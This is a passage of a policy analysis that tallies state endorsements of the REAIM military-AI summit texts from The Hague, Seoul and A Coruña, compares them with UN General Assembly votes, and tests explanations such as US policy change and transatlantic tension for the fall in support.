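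The Assembly also votes each year on an Austrian-sponsored resolution on autonomous weapons. It received 166 votes in favour in 2024, with 3 against and 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In 2025 the vote was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

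These majorities had limited force in Geneva, where states decided the new mandate by consensus. The United States and Russia could lose a vote in New York by more than 150 and still help decide which verb went into the mandate.

### What a yes vote costs

The 167 votes for resolution 80/58 and the 35 endorsements on the closing day in A Coruña came only about two months apart, but they are not directly comparable, because a vote is much easier for a state to give than an endorsement. Neither creates a legal duty. Computer Weekly explains that only Security Council resolutions are binding, and that most other UN resolutions serve to build consensus.

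Resolution 80/58 did not require the states that supported it to change how their defence ministries worked. They encouraged one another to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and agreed to a meeting that they did not have to attend. The Pathways to Action include a request to keep audit trails, which gives members of parliament a basis for questions that a vote for 80/58 does not. If a government endorsed the Pathways and its forces later bombed a school on a program's recommendation, a member could ask to see the audit trail.

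UN procedure also favours a yes vote. The First Committee adopted 63 drafts in autumn 2025, and the Assembly then dealt with them in a single morning. Diplomats in New York have to respond to each draft that comes to a vote, and the UN publishes the names of states that oppose or abstain. The United States was listed as one of five opponents, along with Russia and North Korea, and felt it had to explain its vote. At a REAIM summit, an unsure government can do nothing without being listed as an opponent, and hardly anyone asks for its reasons. So a lukewarm government might well vote yes in New York but not endorse the document in A Coruña.

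The totals also come from groups of different sizes. The 167 votes amount to 87 per cent of the UN's membership, and 16 states took no part in the vote. Only about 80 to 85 countries attended the A Coruña summit. Even the 45 endorsements of July 2026 come to only 23 per cent of the UN's membership, but that calculation treats every country that did not attend as having rejected the text.

Co-sponsorship is a closer UN equivalent of endorsement, because a government has to choose to add its name to the draft. The Dutch delegate counted 63 co-sponsors by the day of the committee vote in November 2025. That is close to the 61 states that supported the Blueprint when the Seoul summit closed, and far more than the 35 that endorsed the A Coruña document three months after the vote. The comparison still favours the UN text, because co-sponsoring a three-day meeting is a smaller commitment for a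 government than endorsing advice on how to run its armed forces, as in A Coruña.

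## How many states endorsed each text, and which ones left

There is no single record of endorsements for the REAIM texts, whereas the UN publishes how each state voted. Each host kept its own count and newspapers often rounded it, so the published totals for the same summit differ.

### The Hague: 57 or 60?

The Government of the Netherlands' official list (2023) of those endorsing the Call to Action from the first summit has 57 names. The page that introduces the list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), is dated the summit's closing day, and Just Security also gave 57 a month later. At the end of the summit, Courthouse News and Dutch News reported that 60 countries had announced their support, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* put the number at more than 60.

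No source explains the difference between 57 and 60. Someone may have rounded up. The opt-out procedure that Boulanin described could also be the cause, because a government that was counted without having made a decision might have asked the Dutch to remove its name. In that case the list shrank after the summit, whereas the A Coruña list grew.

The best figure is 57, because anyone can check it against the list of names. The list contains 56 UN member states and Palestine, a UN observer, which is probably why the title refers to "Countries and Territories".

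### Seoul: 61, but no list of names

Early news reports from the second summit had no total. Lee, in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, wrote that it was not immediately clear how many of the 96 nations present were endorsing the text. Later reports put the number at about 60, though TRT World's headline, *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*, implied exactly 60.

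The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the figure of 61 two days after the Seoul summit. It is the most reliable total for that summit, but the ministry did not name the states in its statement.

It is also unclear whether the number of endorsing states rose later. The REAIM Blueprint ends by inviting more states to join, and some may have done so. In January 2025, RSIS still put the number at "more than 60", which could mean 61 or 65.

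### A Coruña: 35, 40 or 45?

The three figures for A Coruña are all correct for their dates: 35 on the closing day, 40 by 26 February 2026 and 45 on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list on 5 July. Endorsements slowed over that period, with five governments joining in the first three weeks and another five in the following four months. The total may have risen since July, but it would take 16 more endorsements to match Seoul.

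It is mostly impossible to tell which ten governments joined after the summit. The Reuters report from the closing day named seven of the original 35: Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. Any of the other 38 states on the July list could be among the ten.

### Comparing the three summits

The table sets the closing-day counts beside the latest available ones.

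| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing-day count | 57 on the official list, 60 announced | 61 | 35 |
| Latest available count | 57 | 61 (September 2024) | 45 (July 2026) |
| Countries attending | about 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Share of attending countries, closing day | 71% (75% if 60 endorsed) | 64% | 41% |
| Attending countries that had not endorsed | 20 to 23 | 35 | 50 |

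The number of endorsers was roughly level between The Hague and Seoul, going from 57 or 60, depending on the count, to 61. It fell in 2026 on any reasonable choice of figures, though the size of the fall varies. The drop is 43 per cent between the closing days in Seoul and A Coruña, but only 21 per cent from the 57 in The Hague to the 45 of July 2026.

The share of attending countries that endorsed the text had already slipped in 2024. The Seoul summit drew about 16 more countries than the one in The Hague but at most four more endorsements. That may not be a failure for South Korea, since a government that attended without endorsing could still endorse a later text.

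The 2024 share may be too low, because the figure of 96 may include countries whose officials did not take part in the ministerial meeting. The South Korean ministry counted only "over 90" states at that meeting, and TRT World reported that roughly 30 nations did not back the Blueprint, which would mean about 91 countries in all. With 90 countries, the share would be 68 per cent, still below The Hague's and far above A Coruña's.

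It is also unclear how much support the Hague figure reflects, because under an opt-out procedure some of the 57 states may have been only passive supporters. The 61 in Seoul might then represent more real support than the 57 did, even though they were a smaller share of the attending countries. This would not change the size of the 2026 drop, which is measured from the Seoul figure.

### Why late endorsers complicate the shares

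A government can endorse the Pathways without having attended the A Coruña summit, so dividing endorsers by attendees may not give the share of attendees that endorsed. The 45 endorsers in July equal 53 per cent of the 85 countries that attended. RSIS made a similar comparison in February, when it expressed concern that 85 states had attended but only 40 had endorsed. If a country that sent nobody to the summit endorsed the Pathways in May, the percentage would rise although no attending country had changed its position.

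Between 41 and 53 per cent of the attending countries now support the text, depending on how many of the ten late endorsers attended. The exact share can be calculated only with a list of the countries that attended. The closing-day share is safer for comparing summits, although it also assumes that every country that endorsed on the day was there.

Late endorsements also distort the comparison of totals, because only the A Coruña figure includes them. The true fall is therefore more likely to be larger than 26 per cent than smaller. Nobody has published a later total for Seoul, but if it had also gained ten endorsers in the months after the summit closed, its total would have reached 71, and the fall to 45 would be 37 per cent.

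### Who stayed, who left and who joined

The Dutch and Spanish lists together contain 69 names, fewer than half of which appear on both.

| Endorsed | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Both the 2023 and 2026 texts | 33 | Armenia, Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom |
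| The 2023 text but not the 2026 text | 24 | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Estonia, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Latvia, Lithuania, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Palestine, Poland, Qatar, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, Tunisia, United States, Yemen, Zimbabwe |
| The 2026 text but not the 2023 text | 12 | Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |

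REAIM lost 24 of its original 57 supporters, or 42 per cent, and gained 12 new ones, for a net loss of 12. Austria, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, is perhaps the most surprising new supporter. The United States, which opposes such a ban, was among those that left.

The 24 states that "left" endorsed the 2023 Call to Action but not the 2026 text. None is known to have withdrawn its support for the Call to Action, and not endorsing the later text does not cancel the earlier endorsement. Some may not have attended the A Coruña summit. China, the United States and North Macedonia were among those that did, and North Macedonia's defence minister met Margarita Robles there. For most of the others, it is uncertain whether they stayed away from the summit, disliked the text, or are still considering it.

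### What is known about 2024

A full comparison of all three summits would need the names of the 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint, but press reports and commentaries name only some. Daum listed nine: France, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States. *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a news summary, also named Australia, and Kenyan Foreign Policy's *Kenya Backs ‘Blueprint’ for AI Use in Military* (2024) added Kenya. In January 2025, RSIS identified Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines, although one or more of these could have joined after the summit.

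That makes 14 states with a known position in 2024. Eight of them endorsed all three texts: Australia, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, a co-host in Seoul, is almost certainly a ninth. The other 24 states on both the Dutch and Spanish lists probably endorsed the Blueprint too. It would be odd to support the first and third texts but refuse the second, though none of these sources confirms that the 24 endorsed it.

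The United States and Brunei are the only states known to have endorsed the Blueprint but not the Pathways. At least 16 states must have done so, because 61 endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul and only 45 are on the July list for the Pathways. The number is higher if any of those 45 did not endorse the Blueprint.

At least 16 states dropped out between the second and third summits, and most of them cannot be identified. Many were probably among the 24 that had endorsed in The Hague, such as Poland or Jordan, but some may, like Brunei, have supported only the Blueprint. China is the only Hague endorser known to have dropped out in Seoul.

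The missing names make the fall harder to explain. If Qatar endorsed in The Hague and Seoul but not in A Coruña, the reason may lie in the 2026 text or that year's politics. If Qatar had already stayed out in Seoul, nothing that happened in 2026 could have caused its departure. The same problem arises for 22 of the 24 states that left, all except China and the United States.

The states that joined for the first time in 2026 are just as hard to identify. Of the 12 new names on the Spanish list, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine had already endorsed the Blueprint. The other eight are Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Panama and Senegal. Any of them could also have joined in Seoul, so at most eight states joined for the first time in A Coruña, and the real number may be much lower.

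China had dropped out by the Seoul summit, so no more than 56 of the 61 states that endorsed the Seoul text could have endorsed the one from The Hague. At least five were therefore new, including Pakistan, Ukraine and Kenya. The list of supporters also changed between the first two summits, even though the total was stable, but probably less than it did in 2026.

### A more European list

The next table groups the names on the two lists by region. It counts Turkey, Cyprus, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan as European.

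| Region | 2023 list | 2026 list (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35 | 31 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 6 |
| Middle East | 6 | 0 |
| Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Latin America | 3 | 3 |
| Canada and the United States | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 45 |

European states made up 61 per cent of endorsers in 2023 and 69 per cent in 2026. The share also rose, from 53 to 60 per cent, if Europe is defined to exclude Turkey, Cyprus and the three South Caucasus countries.

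The Middle East accounts for half of the net loss. Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar and Yemen endorsed the Call to Action, but none is on the Spanish list. Tunisia, in North Africa, has also left, so Morocco is the only Arab state that supports the latest text. Press coverage of A Coruña focused on the United States and China and hardly mentioned these losses. The loss of the six Middle Eastern names out of 57 is especially significant because armed forces in the region are already using AI in war.

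The totals for Africa and Latin America stayed the same, but most of the African endorsers changed. Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe left, Ghana, Kenya and Senegal joined, and only Morocco endorsed both texts. In Latin America, Chile and Ecuador stayed, El Salvador left and Panama joined. The largest countries in these regions, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa, endorsed neither text.

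Among Asian states, China, Malaysia and Mongolia left the list of endorsers, and Pakistan and the Philippines joined it. Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian states on the 2026 list. In early 2025, RSIS wrote that the first challenge in the region was to persuade more countries to endorse the Blueprint. Eighteen months later, the Pathways had one fewer Southeast Asian supporter than the Blueprint.

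Countries that helped organise the process mostly stayed with it. Singapore, Turkey, Kenya and Chile, where the four in-person consultations before Seoul took place, all endorsed the Pathways. So did France and Pakistan, which helped hold the consultations before A Coruña. A government that agrees to help with such a meeting is probably sympathetic already, so this does not prove that the consultations persuaded anyone.

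### NATO and the European Union

Most of the remaining supporters are American allies, although the United States did not endorse the text. The July list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which have defence treaties with the United States. These 28 states make up 62 per cent of the list.

However, support within NATO fell. Of the alliance's current members, 29 endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. Eight of them are missing from the 2026 list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States. Albania, Hungary and Iceland are on the 2026 list but were not on the 2023 one. This leaves a net loss of five NATO members, out of a net loss of 12 states overall.

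Endorsement fell less in the European Union, where 24 of the 27 members endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and 22 have now endorsed the Pathways. Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states have not endorsed the second text, but it has gained Austria, Hungary and Ireland, the three members that did not endorse the first. Every EU member has therefore endorsed at least one of the two.

The five absent EU members are all in the eastern part of the alliance, and four of them border Russia. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed both texts, and Ukraine endorsed the Pathways on the closing day.

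## Why fewer states endorsed: the explanations tested

Between the closing day in Seoul and July 2026, the number of states supporting the latest REAIM text fell from 61 to 45, a net loss of 16. Of the two powers that dominated the headlines from A Coruña, the United States accounts for one of the 16 and China for none, because China had already declined the Blueprint. Malaysia, which endorsed in The Hague, probably doesn't count toward the loss either, since RSIS did not find it among the Blueprint's supporters.

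The net fall of 16 leaves out any departure offset by a new endorser. Up to eight of the 45 states on Spain's list may not have endorsed the Blueprint, so probably between 16 and 24 states left. Only the United States and Brunei are certain to have done so, which leaves 14 to 22 unidentified.

Most of the others are probably among 21 states that endorsed in The Hague, may have supported the Blueprint afterwards, and are missing from the Spanish list. Seven of the 21 are European members of NATO, six are in the Middle East, and the other eight include Moldova and Zimbabwe. A good explanation for the fall should fit a fair number of these states.

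### A more demanding text

Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If that was the main cause, earlier moves towards detail should also have reduced support, and the states with the most to change should have been the most likely to stop endorsing.

The Seoul summit counts against this explanation. Government representatives there told Lee that the Blueprint was "more action-oriented" than the Call to Action, yet the number of endorsers rose slightly. The Pathways went further, as intended. In December 2025 the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the summit would aim for "realistic, concrete and progressive measures". Perhaps governments tolerated detail up to a point and the Pathways exceeded it, but three summits are too few to test this.

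A government could also have endorsed the REAIM Pathways and ignored any measure it disliked, because the text only invites states to act.

The text became easier to accept in one respect, because the drafters dropped the Seoul clause on human control of nuclear weapons. That clause was prominent enough in 2024 for Asia Business Daily to use it in a headline, *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans*. Dropping it attracted no additional nuclear-armed state, and the United States stopped endorsing.

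The 2026 list of endorsers also fits the prediction poorly. NATO members already had common principles on military AI and would have had relatively little to change, but seven European members are missing from the list. Ghana and Senegal are on it, although they had not endorsed in The Hague. Iceland and Panama are also on it, which fits the prediction better because neither has an army to which the measures would apply.

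Some of the missing states had recently supported stricter rules elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues list El Salvador, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Palestine among the 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. Opposition to limits in principle is therefore unlikely to be why they rejected a voluntary text. But supporting a ban on weapons requires almost nothing of a country that doesn't own them, while keeping audit trails requires staff.

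The added detail may have slowed endorsement simply because more offices had to review the text. A foreign ministry could probably approve the Blueprint's commitment to discuss testing without much help. The Pathways include test requirements for contracts, legal reviews of weapons and a new official, so procurement officers, military lawyers and the defence minister's office might all want to read the text first. Those reviews would delay endorsements more than prevent them. A delay would fit Afina's remark and the ten endorsements that arrived after the summit, but no government has publicly described its approval process.

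### The change in American policy

The explanation is much clearer for the United States itself, whose position changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Under President Biden, it had endorsed the first two REAIM texts, launched the Political Declaration and, as Bruun and colleagues note, convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI in 2024. That autumn it voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. Under Trump, it voted against the next resolution on each subject, opposed the one on AI in nuclear command, and declined to endorse the Pathways.

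Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably contributed to the reversal on autonomous weapons. They also mention geopolitical tension and objections to the wording. They point out that Israel moved in the same direction, from abstaining to voting against.

A stricter REAIM text can't explain the American decision. The United States had already written an even stricter text, the Political Declaration, so under its earlier policy it could easily have accepted the Pathways.

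American defence policy had changed by then. In July 2025 the administration published "Winning the Race", an AI action plan with more than 90 federal policy actions. The Pentagon's AI strategy, with its "any lawful use" standard, came four weeks before the summit. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), a think tank in Tallinn, describes a "clear cultural gap" between American policy, which prioritises speed, and European policy, which prioritises safe and accountable use. It also cites National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which calls for the armed forces to adopt frontier AI (the most capable models) faster and for protection of those models from Chinese influence. In the centre's view, competition with China led the United States to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy.

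Klare points to another influence, the technology industry, whose leaders had argued that international controls on AI, "however mild", threatened the development of advanced models. Klare finds the American votes of 2025 consistent with that argument, but this does not show that companies caused them.

The American objection to UN control of AI does not apply to REAIM. In its 2025 explanation of vote, the United States thanked the Dutch and South Korean sponsors for engaging with it and welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN". Three months later the same two governments backed a non-binding text outside the UN, and the United States still declined to endorse it. A delegation might have objected to paragraph 3 of the Pathways, which notes the adoption of resolution 80/58, because the United States had just opposed that resolution. But the paragraph is one sentence in the introduction,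 and the drafters could have deleted it if it were the only obstacle.

The administration still joins declarations on AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed the declaration, which opposes the unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology, in November 2026. The declaration protects an American lead, whereas the Pathways concern how a country's own forces should behave, a difference that fits the new defence policy well.

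Close cooperation with the United States on AI evidently did not stop governments from endorsing a REAIM text that Washington had declined. Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all signed that declaration in San Francisco, and all five had endorsed the Pathways. India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, also partners in the declaration, appear on neither the Dutch nor the Spanish list. Qatar is the only one of the nine partners that endorsed in The Hague but is missing from the Spanish list.

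### Transatlantic tension

The delegates in A Coruña who spoke to Reuters gave a different account of how American policy reduced support. They said uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. As background, Harjani and Liu, writing for RSIS, cite concern in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland, a Danish territory, as well as disputes over the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

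The United States' decision not to endorse could have discouraged its allies in two ways. An ally might have feared that endorsing the text anyway would look like taking sides, or it might have wanted to know which rules the alliance would follow before committing itself. In both cases, endorsements should have fallen most among American allies, especially those that depend most on American protection.

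Endorsement fell more sharply outside NATO than within it. Apart from the United States, 28 of NATO's current members endorsed the Call to Action, and seven of those (25 per cent) are missing from the 2026 list. Of the 28 endorsers outside NATO, 16 (57 per cent) are missing. It is hard to see how a dispute between the United States and Europe would have discouraged Mongolia or Zimbabwe from endorsing.

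Denmark, which had the most direct quarrel with Washington, endorsed the Pathways. So did Canada, on the closing day.

The pattern within NATO fits the delegates' account better. Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, did not endorse the text, and neither did Slovakia. But other countries on or near Russia's borders, such as Finland and Romania, did.

At least six of the seven missing European allies had also been willing to disagree with Washington in public shortly before. Bruun and colleagues list Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia among the co-sponsors of resolution 80/58, which the United States voted against. They do not name Montenegro, the seventh. A government afraid of offending the Trump administration could have voted for the resolution without co-sponsoring it. The concern over Greenland grew after that vote,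 so these governments may have become more cautious over the winter, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

Military urgency might be a better explanation for some of them. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that European allies need to adopt military AI faster and be able to use it without the United States. A government that expects to need AI-enabled weapons against Russia soon could worry that even voluntary test requirements would slow it down, which is the prisoner's dilemma Brekelmans described. Poland was the only EU member to abstain on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Bruun and colleagues, so it may be wary of new limits in general. But Turkey also abstained and still endorsed the Pathways.

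Dependence on American equipment may also have discouraged some states from endorsing. The Tallinn researchers write that Europeans had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow principles both sides accepted. An ally might now want to buy a program that ranks buildings as targets from an American company that no longer has to provide the records European rules require. Endorsing the Pathways would draw attention to that gap. But Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Japan also rely on American weapons, including the F-35 fighter, and all four endorsed.

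Transatlantic tension might account for up to seven departures, and the case is strongest for the five countries on NATO's eastern side. The delegates may have been right about particular governments, but none of those governments has confirmed it.

### A preference for the UN

Some observers think governments put less effort into REAIM after the UN General Assembly took up military AI in 2024. China is the obvious example, since its ambassador had argued in The Hague that the UN should be the main channel. The table compares China's choices with those of the United States.

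| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted against | Almost certainly voted for |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Voted against | Very probably abstained |
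| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi declaration on AI, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Signed | Not a signatory |

The New Delhi declaration came out of the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting mainly about civilian AI. Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026) lists 91 supporters of the declaration, including Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States.

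China's choices seem to depend more on how specific a text was than on its venue. China endorsed two texts from outside the UN, in The Hague and New Delhi, and withheld support from two UN resolutions. The texts it accepted were the broad Call to Action, a UN resolution that mainly arranged a meeting, and a civilian declaration loose enough for 91 parties to accept. It withheld support from texts with more definite demands about weapons, nuclear command or the work of defence ministries. Nine cases are too few to prove this pattern. If it is right, a more demanding text explains China's behaviour quite well, but China's departure is not part of the fall since Seoul.

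Since January 2025 the United States has supported none of the four UN and REAIM texts on military AI in the table.

Harjani and Liu reject the idea that the UN drew support away from REAIM. They call it misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, REAIM's co-chairs, also sponsored the UN resolutions, and they see the UN work as a way to take ideas from the summits to more countries. This is a fair description of what the sponsors wanted, but it is weaker evidence of how other states saw the UN work. A foreign ministry with two people working on arms control might decide that the UN meeting in June 2026 was enough, whoever had proposed it.

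The list of co-sponsors still gives their view some support. Bruun and colleagues name 50 of the 68 governments that sponsored or co-sponsored resolution 80/58, and 38 of those 50 are on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list for the Pathways. So most active governments worked through the UN in addition to REAIM.

The other 12 co-sponsored the UN text in the autumn but did not endorse the Pathways in February. Five of them, including Brazil and Nigeria, had not endorsed in The Hague either. A preference for the UN could explain the choice of the remaining seven, Moldova and the six European allies.

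Fourteen of the 21 missing states are not among the named co-sponsors. Some may be among the 18 governments that Bruun and colleagues leave out. But if Jordan, Rwanda or Tunisia had moved its efforts from REAIM to the UN, its activity at the UN would probably be more visible. Low interest in both forums fits these states better.

The secretary-general's 2025 report recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN could cause fragmentation and undermine more inclusive efforts. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, addresses the same problem. It suggests that the June exchanges could lead to a single consolidated forum, but that this would probably be difficult because existing initiatives are a patchwork and great powers are reluctant to join in making common norms. A government worried about fragmentation had a reason to stop endorsing REAIM texts,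 but it would have had the same reason in Seoul, when the Netherlands and South Korea were already planning to go to the General Assembly.

### Delay, fatigue and slow approval

The postponement from September 2025 to February 2026 may have reduced attention to REAIM, as RSIS believes. But South Korea used a Security Council debate in September 2025 to launch the Global Commission's report, which Bruun and colleagues describe as a chance for the REAIM process to keep up its activities.

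Attendance fell from 96 countries in Seoul in 2024 to 85 in A Coruña, which can explain about seven of the 26 endorsements lost between the two closing days. If the same share of countries had endorsed in A Coruña as in Seoul, the closing-day total would have fallen from 61 to about 54, but it fell to 35. The other 19 endorsements were lost because a smaller share of the countries attending endorsed the text.

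The evidence for slow national approval is firmer, and this is the only explanation that the endorsement counts support. Ten governments endorsed after the summit, so the initial count of 35 understated the text's eventual support. These later endorsements closed 38 per cent of the 26-state gap. However, some of the ten may have endorsed late because they changed their minds or did not attend the summit.

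Slow government procedures become a less convincing explanation with time, because endorsements slowed after February. Even if endorsements continued at the slower rate, the total would not reach 61 until about August 2027. A few governments may still be working through their procedures, but five months is a long time to approve a text without legal force.

Some states may have had no procedure to work through because they had no settled policy on military AI. When the secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied. A year later, 31 replied to the request for views on military AI more broadly. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. A government without a position on military AI could accept the general language of the Call to Action fairly easily, but its officials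 would have had much more to consider in the Pathways.

Fatigue with declarations is harder to test. By 2026, governments had faced three REAIM texts, the Political Declaration, a French-hosted declaration on human control of weapons and several UN resolutions. A small foreign ministry could reasonably have lost patience. But Sina reports that more than 80 countries initially signed the New Delhi declaration and that others joined later, so governments were not tired of AI declarations in general. They may have been tired of military ones, or the New Delhi text may have been easier to endorse.

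### Which departures each explanation covers

These explanations can overlap. A Polish official, for example, might have found the test requirements inconvenient, wondered what Washington would do next and put off the decision until after the UN meeting. The table gives the explanation that best fits each group of probable departures.

| Probable departures | Best fit | Strength of the evidence |
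|---|---|---|
| United States | Change of administration and defence policy | Strong, although it gave no public reason |
| Seven European NATO members | Transatlantic tension, military urgency, a preference for the UN or slow approval | Circumstantial; nothing separates the four |
| Moldova | A preference for the UN or slow approval | Weak; rests on its co-sponsorship of the UN resolution |
| Six Middle Eastern states | Low interest, or discomfort with a more concrete text | A guess |
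| Azerbaijan, El Salvador, Mongolia, Rwanda, Serbia, Tunisia and Zimbabwe | Low interest, absence from the summit or limited staff | A guess |
| Brunei | None | No evidence |

The published explanations account least well for the Middle Eastern states. The delegates' remarks about transatlantic relations do not apply to them. All six dropped off the list, which looks more like the result of a shared cause than six separate oversights. Regional politics, a common dislike of the text or poor attendance could each explain this.

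If Boulanin is right about the opt-out procedure in The Hague, states such as Yemen or Iraq might have appeared on the first list without actively deciding to endorse. Such states would probably have dropped out once a host required explicit endorsement.

But that cannot easily explain the whole fall, because the Seoul total was too high. If none of the 21 missing states endorsed the Blueprint, the total would be only 47 even if every state on the 2026 list endorsed it, along with the United States and Brunei. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61. At least 14 more supporters would have to be states that endorsed only in Seoul, and Brunei is the only such state anyone has named. Many of the 21 probably supported the Blueprint in 2024 and left afterwards.

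## Whether summits open to companies and civil society can build norms for military AI

The governments behind REAIM want states to sign the summit texts, and they hope that armed forces will come to treat the content as normal. In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published a well-known account of how norms gain this kind of acceptance, drawing mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war.

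In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm begins with people who hold strong views about how states should behave and set out to persuade governments. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, who helped found the Red Cross after witnessing the battle of Solferino. If these promoters win over enough governments, others follow quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to belong, look legitimate and be well regarded. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a cascade. Many norms never reach the final stage, when officials follow the norm without debating it, much as few people now argue about whether armies may shoot medics.

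The cascade starts at a tipping point, which past cases suggest is rarely reached before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink offered this rule tentatively and admitted that nobody had a theory of why tipping happens. They also thought that some states matter more than others, and called a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain, which both produced landmines, were plausible critical states for the landmine ban. About 60 states supported the ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The cascade continued even though the United States, which had supported the idea at first, refused to sign the treaty.

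### REAIM and the one-third mark

A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64 states. The Seoul text had 61 endorsers, a few short of that, and the A Coruña text had 45 by July 2026, about 19 short.

A more generous count includes every state that has endorsed any of the three texts. The Dutch and Spanish lists, together with Brunei, give 70 names, of which 69 are UN members, or 36 per cent of the membership. By this count, which includes China and the United States, REAIM has already passed the one-third mark, but no cascade followed. Counting votes for the UN resolution on military AI instead would put support far above a third.

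These figures don't measure adoption, though, because a government can endorse a text and change nothing. The adoption of women's suffrage could be measured by counting the countries where women could vote. A similar measure for military AI would be something like the number of armies that refuse to use a target-ranking program in conditions where they have not tested it. That number could be far below 61.

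It is also hard to say what the REAIM norm is. Finnemore and Sikkink report the argument that clear, specific norms work better than complicated ones. "Do not use landmines" is simple enough for a conscript to remember. The Pathways contain 21 recommendations, several softened by phrases such as "where appropriate", and a government could follow half of them and reasonably describe itself as compliant.

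Research they cite also suggests that norms spread well when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to injury is short, as when a child steps on a mine and loses a leg. With the target-ranking program, the chain runs through old data, a ranking, a screen and a tired officer, and people can argue for years about which step failed.

### The Safe Schools Declaration

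Voluntary texts can still attract a lot of support. Governments that endorse the Safe Schools Declaration commit to protecting education in wartime and to using guidelines against the military use of schools, for example as barracks. Norway and Argentina led the consultations on it. On 29 May 2015, the day it opened, 37 states endorsed it, according to WUNRN's *Safe Schools Declaration & Endorsements* (2016). That is close to the 35 that had endorsed the REAIM document on the closing day in A Coruña.

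The list passed 50 before the end of 2015 but gained only six names in 2016. It then grew much faster, reaching 100 by November 2019 according to Theirworld's *Safe Schools Declaration*, so roughly 40 states joined in under three years. This looks like a modest cascade, and it happened without the United States, China or Russia, although France and Britain had joined. Growth has since slowed. The total was 123 by June 2026, according to *Safe Schools Declaration Endorsements* from the Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA), a group of UN agencies and non-governmental organisations that promotes the declaration.

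The Safe Schools Declaration has kept the same text since 2015. A government can endorse it at any time by writing to Norway, and later conferences in Argentina, Spain and Nigeria covered how to carry it out. REAIM has produced a new text at each summit, so every supporter has to decide again and the count restarts at zero. If the Netherlands and South Korea had kept the Call to Action as the main text and used later summits to add guidance, its number of endorsements could have fallen only if governments had formally withdrawn. That would have hidden some loss of interest, but it would also have spared small foreign ministries two rounds of approval.

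Evidence on whether soldiers stopped using schools is mixed. GCPEA's *Practical Impact of the Safe Schools Declaration* (2022) looked at 13 countries that had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2016 and had at least one report of military use in the following years. Reported incidents fell from at least 180 in 2015 to about 70 in 2020. They declined in five countries, including Afghanistan and South Sudan, and rose in Iraq and Sudan. In the other six, they stayed level or were too rare to show a trend.

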